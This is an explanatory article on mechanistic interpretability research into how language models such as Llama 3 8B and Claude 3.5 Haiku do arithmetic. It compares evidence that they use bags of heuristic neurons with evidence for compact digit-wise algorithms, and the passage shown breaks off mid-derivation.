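# Evidence that language models compute by bags of heuristics rather than compact algorithms

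## What it means for a language model to use an algorithm, and how researchers look for one

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts its billions of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts existing text well. Models learn to add this way, even though no programmer writes in a rule for addition. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that examines the internal workings of trained networks to find out how they produce their answers. Arithmetic has become one of its standard test cases, partly because people already know several ways to add and can work out beforehand what each would look like inside a network.

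A language model that completes "36+59=" with "95" may carry a one from the units to the tens, as children learn to do at school. It may also have stored the sum from its training text, or use a method that no textbook describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path to estimate the total and another to determine its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method, so researchers can't rely on its explanation to identify the algorithm.

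### Three ways to get 95

Column addition, the method taught in school, adds numbers digit by digit from the right. To add 36 and 59, you first add 6 and 9 to get 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then you add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which makes the answer 95. Anyone who knows the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length this way. A compact algorithm is a procedure like this one, whose description is much shorter than a list of the cases it handles, though how much shorter it has to be is debatable.

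If a model worked this way, its accuracy on a particular sum would not depend on whether that sum had appeared in the training text. Its errors would look like mistakes in a step, such as dropping the carry and answering 85 instead of 95. Longer numbers would need more of the same steps, but a network has a fixed number of layers in which to pass a carry along, so even a model that used a carrying procedure could run out of layers on a long enough sum. Failure on long numbers is therefore weaker evidence against an algorithm than it first appears.

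A model that had only memorised sums would hold a lookup table of them. A table for adding pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million entries. Such a model would do well on sums it had seen and fail on the rest, whatever their length. Its accuracy would depend mostly on how common a sum is in ordinary text, and little on how hard it is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a roughly similar effect in GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This shows that GPT-4 favoured common answers, but not that it used a lookup table.

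Another possibility, between these, is that the model combines many heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that favours a set of answers without settling on one. Two examples are "ends in 6 plus ends in 9 gives ends in 5" and "thirties plus fifties gives something from 80 to 98". Together they leave 85 and 95, and a further rule, such as one for totals in the nineties, must decide between them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call a large unordered collection of such rules a "bag of heuristics" and argue that several language models do arithmetic with one. Such a model should get many new sums right, because the rules cover parts of sums and a new sum is mostly made of parts the model has seen. It should do badly outside the range in which it learned the rules. Its wrong answers should often be half right, with the correct last digit but the wrong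 size, or the reverse.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the usual vocabulary for this kind of question in his book *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as an example. He argued that understanding the register requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds, because the total should not depend on the order of the goods, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and which steps turn the inputs into the output. Cash registers mostly use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the physical parts, here wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with none of the same hardware.

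If a network uses heuristics, its algorithm, the middle level of description, consists of many partial rules rather than the single procedure one might have expected. The descriptions at the other two levels stay the same: the network still computes sums, mostly correct ones, and still does so through tensor operations, meaning matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Whether a trained network has such a middle level is disputed.

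Marr also stressed that the choice of algorithm depends on the representation. For example, Arabic numerals are easier to add and multiply than Roman ones. This matters for language models because many of them take in "226" as one unit, with no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they studied combine digits in this way, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

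It has proved difficult to tell from a language model's errors alone whether it uses a compact algorithm or a set of heuristics, although Marr wrote that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways". Summing up earlier evaluations, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes accuracy that drops quickly as numbers lengthen and carries accumulate. This would fit a carrying procedure that needs more layers than the model has, but it would equally fit a set of rules that covers too few cases. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separated the effects of length and carries. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among numbers of the same length it did not fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grew. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model works column by column and makes mistakes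 in the carries. However, the results pool answers that models gave directly with answers they reached after writing out some reasoning, so they cannot isolate what happens inside the network before it writes anything.

### What happens in one forward pass

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. In Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that much of this research uses, a whole number of up to three digits is one token, so "36+59=" is four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The model turns each token into a vector, a list that may hold hundreds or many thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

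*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream at each token position. The stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Layers have two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At the start, the stream above "=" holds nothing about 36 or 59, and it is attention heads that copy the operands across. The second part, the MLP, works on each position separately, and it is where most of the argument about heuristics takes place. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, propose reading each MLP neuron as a pair of vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*.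 For a stream vector *x*, the layer's output (leaving out a constant) is

f(*x*·*k*₁)*v*₁ + f(*x*·*k*₂)*v*₂ + …

with one term for every neuron. The product *x*·*k* measures how well the stream matches the neuron's pattern, the function f typically sets negative matches to zero, and the neuron then adds its fixed vector *v* in proportion to what remains. In arithmetic, a key might match "the total lies between 80 and 98" and the value might favour the tokens 80 to 98.

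To test this reading, Geva and colleagues took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and gave graduate students the passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as passages ending in a time range. The values were harder to interpret. They tended to favour the word that followed the pattern only in the upper layers, and even there a neuron's top-ranked word matched the next word of its strongest example only about 3.5% of the time, although chance would give far less. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was one that no single neuron in it ranked first. Adding up many weak preferences can therefore produce an answer that no neuron would give alone, which a bag of heuristics requires.

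After the last layer, the network compares the final stream vector with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. Because the stream is a sum, the logit of "95" is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step, so a researcher can work out how much each neuron added to it.

A forward pass is one run through the model, from input text to a prediction of the next token. The claims about heuristics and algorithms concern what happens within a single pass. A model that writes out its working takes its own text back in as input for the next pass, so it can follow column addition in writing, whatever each separate pass does. This makes a large difference to performance. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition but did very poorly at multiplication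 and division, and that the models that did better used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

### Reading and editing internal states

The least invasive method, probing, reads a network's internal vectors without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover some quantity from those vectors, for instance 95 from the stream above "=". Nikankin and colleagues trained one for every layer and position in Llama 3 8B, each choosing among a thousand possible answers. The probes could recover the answer reliably only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of the model's 32 onwards. This narrows down where the answer appears, but a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a small network built so that a probe finds information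 that has no influence on the output.

Researchers use activation patching to test which components of a model influence its output. They run the model on one prompt, save its internal values, and then run it on a second prompt while replacing a component's value with the saved one. Nikankin and colleagues patched values from prompts like "21+17=" into prompts like "226−68=". If the probability of 158 drops and the probability of 38 rises, the component carries information that distinguishes the two problems.

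Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a component's value from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose either of two components can supply the last digit of 95. Spoiling one changes nothing because the other still works, so a test for necessity would miss both, while a test for sufficiency would find both. Some networks also have backup components that become active only when another fails, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these restored about 70% of the lost effect. If knocking out a component changes little, that component may therefore be one rule among many or part of an orderly mechanism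 with a backup.

Ablation is a less precise test than patching. Researchers set a component to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and check what the model can no longer do. For example, they might switch off the neurons for "ends in 5" and see whether the model still completes "36+59=" with 95. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. They prefer patching to both, because a well-chosen pair of prompts isolates one difference and tends to leave the network in a more normal state.

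Once patching has picked out a set of components, usually called a circuit, the next step is to check how much of the work it does. Researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (circuit only − nothing intact) ÷ (full model − nothing intact)

In Nikankin and colleagues' version, the score in each condition is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so the full model scores 1 on "36+59=" if 95 has the highest logit. Their circuit for Llama 3 8B averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations, on problems the model got right. This is good evidence that they had found where the arithmetic happens, but it doesn't show how, because a circuit that stores sums and a circuit that carries digits could both score 0.96.

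An interchange intervention goes further, because researchers must use the proposed algorithm to predict the result of the swap in advance. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it adds the first two and stores their sum at some location. They run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the value at that location, which should be 9. They then run it on 1, 2, 3 with the saved value inserted. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The same test would work for carrying. There is no carry in "31+52=", so if its carry value were inserted into "36+59=", a model that uses column addition should answer 85 instead of 95. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

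This requires knowing what to swap, and a carry could be stored as a direction spread across hundreds of neurons rather than in any particular one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the part to swap. The method rotates the internal vector into new coordinates, exchanges a few of them between two runs, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay frozen. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), 16 coordinates of the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B were enough to swap the total of an ordinary addition with about 100% accuracy.

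*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) reports a less clear result from the three-number test on GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller model that the researchers had trained further until it added numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. Between those layers, the best partial-sum hypothesis was that the model had added the first two numbers, but this predicted the results of only some swaps. The researchers concluded that the same layer holds different quantities for different inputs.

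One hypothesis in that experiment, that the swapped part contains the total of all three numbers, did score perfectly at every layer, even the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. A part large enough to hold all the inputs will pass a test for holding their sum, because swapping it swaps all the inputs. Geiger and colleagues had found the same problem in a language task, where a representation that seemed to encode a relation between two words, with 100% accuracy, only stored the two words side by side. They detected this by checking whether the representation could be split into the two words. For a sum, the corresponding check is whether the part that seems to hold 95 can be separated into a 36 and a 59.

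## Arithmetic by heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B

The best-known case for a bag of heuristics is a study by Nikankin and colleagues, released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello also used the phrase in 2024. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models learn a reusable procedure for arithmetic or memorise sums from their training text, and concluded that the models do neither.

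Most of the detail comes from Llama 3 8B, but the researchers repeated their main experiments on the larger Llama 3 70B and on two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave none of these models extra training in arithmetic, to see what ordinary training produces. Every prompt had four tokens (a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign). Their running example was "226−68=", which the model should complete with 158. The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and the researchers excluded problems whose answer was negative or too large for a single token. Division meant whole-number division, so "45÷4=" should give 11.

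The four models differ a lot in how well they do on such prompts:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores overstate how well the two older models divide, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. Llama 3 8B does all four operations well enough that it makes sense to ask how it does them. It's less clear what to expect inside a model that gets 4% of subtractions right.

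### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

The first step was to patch whole attention heads and MLP layers, one at a time, with values from other problems. For a patch from "21+17=" into "226−68=", where the two answers are *r*′ = 38 and *r* = 158, the researchers measured the effect as the average of two relative changes,

effect = ½ [ (P\*(*r*′) − P(*r*′)) / P(*r*′) + (P(*r*) − P\*(*r*)) / P\*(*r*) ]

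where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. If a patch raised the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and cut that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3, the two terms would be 4 and 2, and the effect would be 3.

Only a few attention heads had much effect. Addition, subtraction and division needed six each, and multiplication needed twenty. Three heads were used in all four operations. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the final position, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Performance stayed the same when the researchers stopped earlier tokens from passing information to the tokens these heads read, so the heads seem to copy each operand separately, without any partial result.

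The first MLP layer also mattered at the operand and operator positions. It appears to encode some properties of each number before information about the number moves to other positions. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. The rest of the computation happens at the final position, in the middle and late MLP layers. This fits the earlier probing result that the answer could be recovered only from layer 16 onwards, when information about both operands has reached the final position.

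The circuit's average faithfulness of 0.96 comes from comparing logits, so it isn't the share of answers the circuit gets right. If the right answer has a logit of 19.6 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.98, but the circuit still gives the wrong answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched single neurons in the late layers and ranked them by effect. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness when the rest were set to their averages. Over 16 layers, this gives 3,200 neurons for each operation. On average, the sets for two different operations share 54% of their combined members. From this point, the researchers treated the four operations as separate circuits.

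### What the neurons respond to

The researchers studied what a neuron does by recording its activation at the final position for every pair of operands and plotting the results as a grid. Many grids showed a recognisable pattern, such as a diagonal band or a regular lattice. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and its value vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers used patterns like these to define five types of rule.

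| Type | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in some interval | Subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Multiplications involving multiples of 13; favours 585, 936 and 546, all multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | The digits of an operand or the result fit a template | Additions whose result has 6 as its tens digit; favours 164, 163 and 464 |
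| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Subtractions of a number from itself; favours 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Divisions that give 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

All of these examples are what Nikankin and colleagues call direct heuristics, in which the neuron's activation depends on both operands and its value vector promotes answers that fit. Indirect heuristics depend on only one operand, and their value vectors often promote no sensible answer. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 responds in addition when an operand is small, yet the numbers its value vector promotes most are 922, 169 and 322. The researchers interpret such neurons as supplying features for later layers. A bag of heuristics in this sense has some internal order, because some rules feed others.

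The researchers sorted the neurons automatically. For a rule that *k* problems satisfy, the program finds the *k* problems to which a neuron contributes most. The neuron counts as implementing the rule if at least 0.6 of those problems satisfy it. For example, with operands from 0 to 300, 4,216 subtractions have an answer between 150 and 180, so a neuron gets that label if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 problems are among them. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies the neuron's activation by the logit that its value vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron can receive several labels. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers chose the 0.6 threshold after estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches different thresholds produced.

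### How weak contributions add up to 158

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 can't single out 158 by itself, because its rule covers 31 answers. As a simplified example, suppose two more rules apply, one for results that end in 8 and one for results with 5 as the tens digit, and each rule adds one unit to the logit of every answer it covers.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
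|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Among the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 satisfies all three rules, while 20 others satisfy two and 188 satisfy one. To get probabilities, a model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If each rule added one unit to the logits of the numbers that satisfy it, 158 would rank first with a probability of only about 1.4%. If each rule added six units, its probability would be about 95%. A few rules are therefore enough to identify the answer, but giving it a high probability takes a lot of combined support, which many overlapping neurons can provide.

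The illustration also suggests that without the rule for a final 8, the ten answers from 150 to 159 would tie for first place. Problems whose answers don't end in 8 would be unaffected.

### Removing the rules

In their first ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues took one label at a time and set the activations of all neurons with that label to zero. They then tested the model on 100 problems that satisfied the label's rule and 100 that didn't. For example, "226−68=" satisfies the rule "the first operand is even". Accuracy on the problems that satisfied the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it generally fell less on the others.

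The model still gets most of these problems right after the 29-point drop. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons have poor recall, meaning they stay inactive on problems their own rule covers, so removing them makes no difference there. Several rules also support each answer, and the rules that remain may be enough.

The second experiment dealt with the redundancy by removing many rules at once. For each problem, the researchers listed all the rules it satisfied, given its operands and correct answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons that matched rules the problem did not satisfy. Switching off the neurons for the satisfied rules lowered accuracy far more in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

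This is the study's best evidence that the labels are meaningful, because they let a researcher predict which neurons the model needs for a particular sum. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer. The researchers used the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove, and many of those neurons raise the logits of answers like it. Switching off neurons that favour numbers between 150 and 180 should make 158 less likely, whatever procedure activated them.

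### Wrong answers and earlier stages of training

A bag of heuristics could fail on a problem because too few heuristics apply to it, or because those that apply give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. The researchers concluded that when the model fails, it usually has the relevant heuristics, but they don't raise the correct answer's logit enough.

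That may well be correct, but we would expect something close to the second result under any account. If a model gives a wrong answer, the correct one didn't have the highest logit, so it isn't surprising that the neurons feeding that logit contributed less. It would be more informative to know which wrong answers the model gave, and whether they were partly right, as a bag of heuristics predicts, or looked like dropped carries.

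Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the heuristics had replaced some earlier method, using published copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers saved during training. They examined copies 10,000 training steps apart, from step 23,000, the earliest they considered good at arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually over that period. At each stage, neurons that kept the same role to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total effect on average. The others mattered less and faded as training went on. Removing the neurons that matched a problem also destroyed accuracy at every stage.

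Nikankin and colleagues say on their project page that this makes "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely". It does make it unlikely that Pythia had a separate method running on other neurons, at least from step 23,000 onwards. But Pythia is a poor model for finding a general method of arithmetic, because it gets fewer than a third of additions right even when fully trained. There is no comparable training history for Llama 3 8B, which is much better at arithmetic and might have developed differently.

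### Whether it follows that there is no algorithm

The ablations show that the model needs these neurons, but they don't show that the neurons form an unordered collection, because removing parts of an orderly procedure would also ruin the answers. The case against an algorithm therefore depends heavily on the neurons' labels. If each label describes everything its neuron does, positing an algorithm would add little to the explanation.

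People defined the labels, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to impose their own categories on models. For remainders alone, their program tested each operand and the result against 83 possibilities, such as even, odd, or one more than a multiple of 3. It accepted a match even if 40% of a neuron's top problems broke the rule. A label may therefore fit its neuron only roughly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circular codes for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a neuron that responds to such a code could easily be mislabeled as following a remainder rule.

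Many labels also describe the result of the calculation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same classification to an important set of addition neurons in Llama 3 8B. They assigned 808 labels for digit patterns in the result and 596 for its remainder, compared with 222 for digit patterns in an operand. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 has to combine the last digits of both operands correctly, but the label doesn't show how it does this. It could use a small lookup table of digit pairs or a single mechanism that works for all digits, but only the lookup table would be a heuristic in the intended sense.

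*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that the addition rules are tidier than the full list of types implies. It traced the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, uses for the 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. It then scored how well each neuron's contribution separates sums with a given final digit from all other sums, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every final digit had at least one neuron that scored above 0.9, and the best neuron, for sums ending in 1, scored 0.999. The same search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9 found a single good neuron for odd and even sums, a single one for multiples of 5, and essentially none for 3, 7 or 9.

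The neurons seem to follow the decimal system, since remainders after division by 10, 2 and 5 are the ones that a number's last digit determines. A random assortment of number facts would probably not show this pattern. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may have tracked the approximate size of the sum instead. These findings suggest that the neurons for addition form a more systematic set, which is consistent with the multiples-of-13 neuron because that neuron belongs to the multiplication circuit.

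In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B uses separate groups of neurons to compute the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum. For each column, they found a group of neurons whose activation indicates which digits the model is adding there, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then copied one group's activations from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, so if the units group controls only the last digit, copying its activations from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 578 to 573.

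Over 200 pairs of additions, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When the units swap didn't work cleanly, some of the probability went to answers in which the tens digit had also changed. On average, about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to one of the groups, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. The experiment shows that different neurons handle different digits to a considerable extent, but it leaves much unexplained.

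These tests used problems without carries. In a further test, the researchers inserted the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. Column addition would carry the 1 and change the answer from 578 to 582. The answer that gained most was 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit. Carries must therefore depend on something outside the units group. The model appears to work out the digits in parallel, which differs from the schoolbook method but is much more organised than an unordered bag of heuristics.

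Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the two accounts are compatible. In a small set of neurons they inspected by eye, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. If this holds generally, what Nikankin and colleagues classified as heuristics may be fragments of a procedure that works on each digit separately. Baeumel and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

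The results above are for models that read and write a number like 158 as a single token, so they must produce all three digits in one forward pass. Baeumel and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that writes one digit at a time. When it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, between 70% and 90% of the neurons in its late layers were sensitive to the hundreds column, and none were sensitive to the units. A smaller group, in only a few layers, was sensitive to the tens and might check for a carry. Gemma can leave the units for a later pass. Llama 3's bag of heuristics for whole answers may therefore be partly a result of how it divides text into tokens.

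Another limitation is that Nikankin and colleagues used only correctly answered problems to find the circuit. This common practice keeps out noise, but the search could have missed components that matter mainly on harder problems. In Pythia, the search for subtraction neurons used only the 4% of problems that the model answered correctly.

Finally, the study did not test its account against a rival one. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) contrasts its method with that of Nikankin and colleagues, who inferred their heuristics from neuron activity. It defines several candidate explanations from the task itself, including the correct rule, and compares how well each one predicts what the model does. For addition, an equivalent test would compare the bag of heuristics with a digit-by-digit procedure on cases where they predict different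 answers.

### Symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only bare sums, such as "36+59=". A model might use different rules for the same sum in a story or a line of code. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* gives some reason to suspect this, as it reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, uses substantially different computations on closely related two-number problems.

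In July 2026 Naganna and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and 1B on the same arithmetic problems written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, always arranged so that the answer was the next token. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B got 75% right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. The 1B model got 21% right as symbols and 73% as code.

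For each format and operation, the researchers ranked late-layer neurons by their effect on correctly solved problems, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included lower-ranked ones. This suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, supplemented by more specialised ones.

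They then tested whether the shared neurons were sufficient and necessary. When they set every other MLP neuron in the late layers to its average, the model came close to its full score on addition and subtraction once the shared neurons were drawn from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing an equal number at random had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and the layers before 16 intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only if the rest of the model has already found the operands and moved them to the final position.

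Next, the researchers took problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from code or word problems into symbolic problems corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, using neurons from the top 50 or so per layer. It corrected 80–85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

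Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment gives better evidence that the circuit is the same than that the neurons' state causes the failure. By the late layers of a successful run, these neurons are already promoting the right answer, so copying their activations into the failed run mostly transfers that answer. This shows that the failed run could have used the answer if it had been available. The original error might still have occurred earlier, for instance in attention heads that brought the wrong operand to the final position.

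The shared neurons rule out the shallowest kind of heuristic, one tied to how a problem is written. The model seems to convert all three formats into a common form before it calculates. Both a compact algorithm and a collection of rules about operands and results would benefit from this, since such rules apply to the numbers regardless of the wording.

The researchers also classified the shared neurons separately in each format, using the method and the 0.6 threshold of Nikankin and colleagues. If a neuron implements a fixed rule, its labels should stay the same. Only 30.6% of the labelled neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. This criterion is strict, because one additional label in one format counts as a mismatch. Shuffling the labels at random gave about 5% for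 addition and less for the rest. A more lenient measure, the overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, averaged 0.75 out of 1. Most neurons thus keep roughly the same role, but for many of them the exact rule a researcher would assign depends on how the problem was phrased.

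## Parallel pathways for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The neuron study of Llama 3 8B catalogued many rules but showed little of how one rule feeds into another. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two companion papers that trace such connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Both papers use "36+59=" as an example and report that Haiku estimates the size of the sum, works out the last digit separately, and combines the two.

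### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's MLP layers, made up of 30 million units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. They trained the substitute to reproduce the real MLP outputs while using few features at once. Only about 235 features are active on an average token, and many respond to something a person can recognise.

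The substitute has a reconstruction error of about 22%. For a given prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as error terms, which they can't interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between the input tokens, features, error terms and possible answers.

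Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they test it by changing features in Haiku itself. They usually flip the sign of a group's activation, since setting it to zero often has too little effect. They then check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

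Features are much easier to label for addition, because researchers can test them on every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity at the "=" for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and displayed it in operand plots, a type of plot they borrowed from Nikankin and colleagues. A vertical or horizontal stripe means the feature responds to one operand, a diagonal band means it responds to a range of sums, and a regular grid means it responds to the last digits of both operands.

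The plots also revealed labelling mistakes. The researchers had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it in examples from ordinary text, but the feature was for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Both labels fit the same text, but they describe different steps of the calculation.

### From 36+59 to 95

The graph for "36+59=" contains these steps, among others:

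| Stage | Rough path | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | Add a number near 57 | Add a number ending in 9 |
| Both operands | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Both paths feed into features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer "95". Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision, so the split into "rough" and "exact" is a simplification. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

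Both papers call the features in the middle row lookup table features. Haiku needs an intermediate step like this between reading the operands and representing their sum, because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two operands. Such a feature would add one contribution from each operand and become active if the total passed a threshold. Suppose it were active for 1+4 and 2+3, to detect sums of 5. Together, those two problems supply the same four contributions as 1+3 and 2+4. If 1+4 and 2+3 both pass the threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must pass it too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

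A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" avoids this problem, because it only has to detect that both conditions hold. Later features can then combine several such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues found that features promoting numbers that end in 5 receive input from "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and similar pairs. The weights between these features don't depend on the prompt, so the pattern isn't specific to 36+59. The weights also show how the rules feed into one another, which is why Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag, though that leaves open whether such a graph counts as an algorithm.

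### Why a rough estimate is enough

Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if Haiku has computed that the last digit is 5, the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on. A simple description is that Haiku answers with the candidate nearest its estimate of the sum. With an estimate of 92, it would answer 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. With an estimate of 89, it would answer 85, because 85 is 4 away and 95 is 6 away.

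In general, if the true sum is *s* and the estimate is *e*, the closest competitors are *s* − 10 and *s* + 10. The true sum is nearer than both whenever

|*e* − *s*| < 5.

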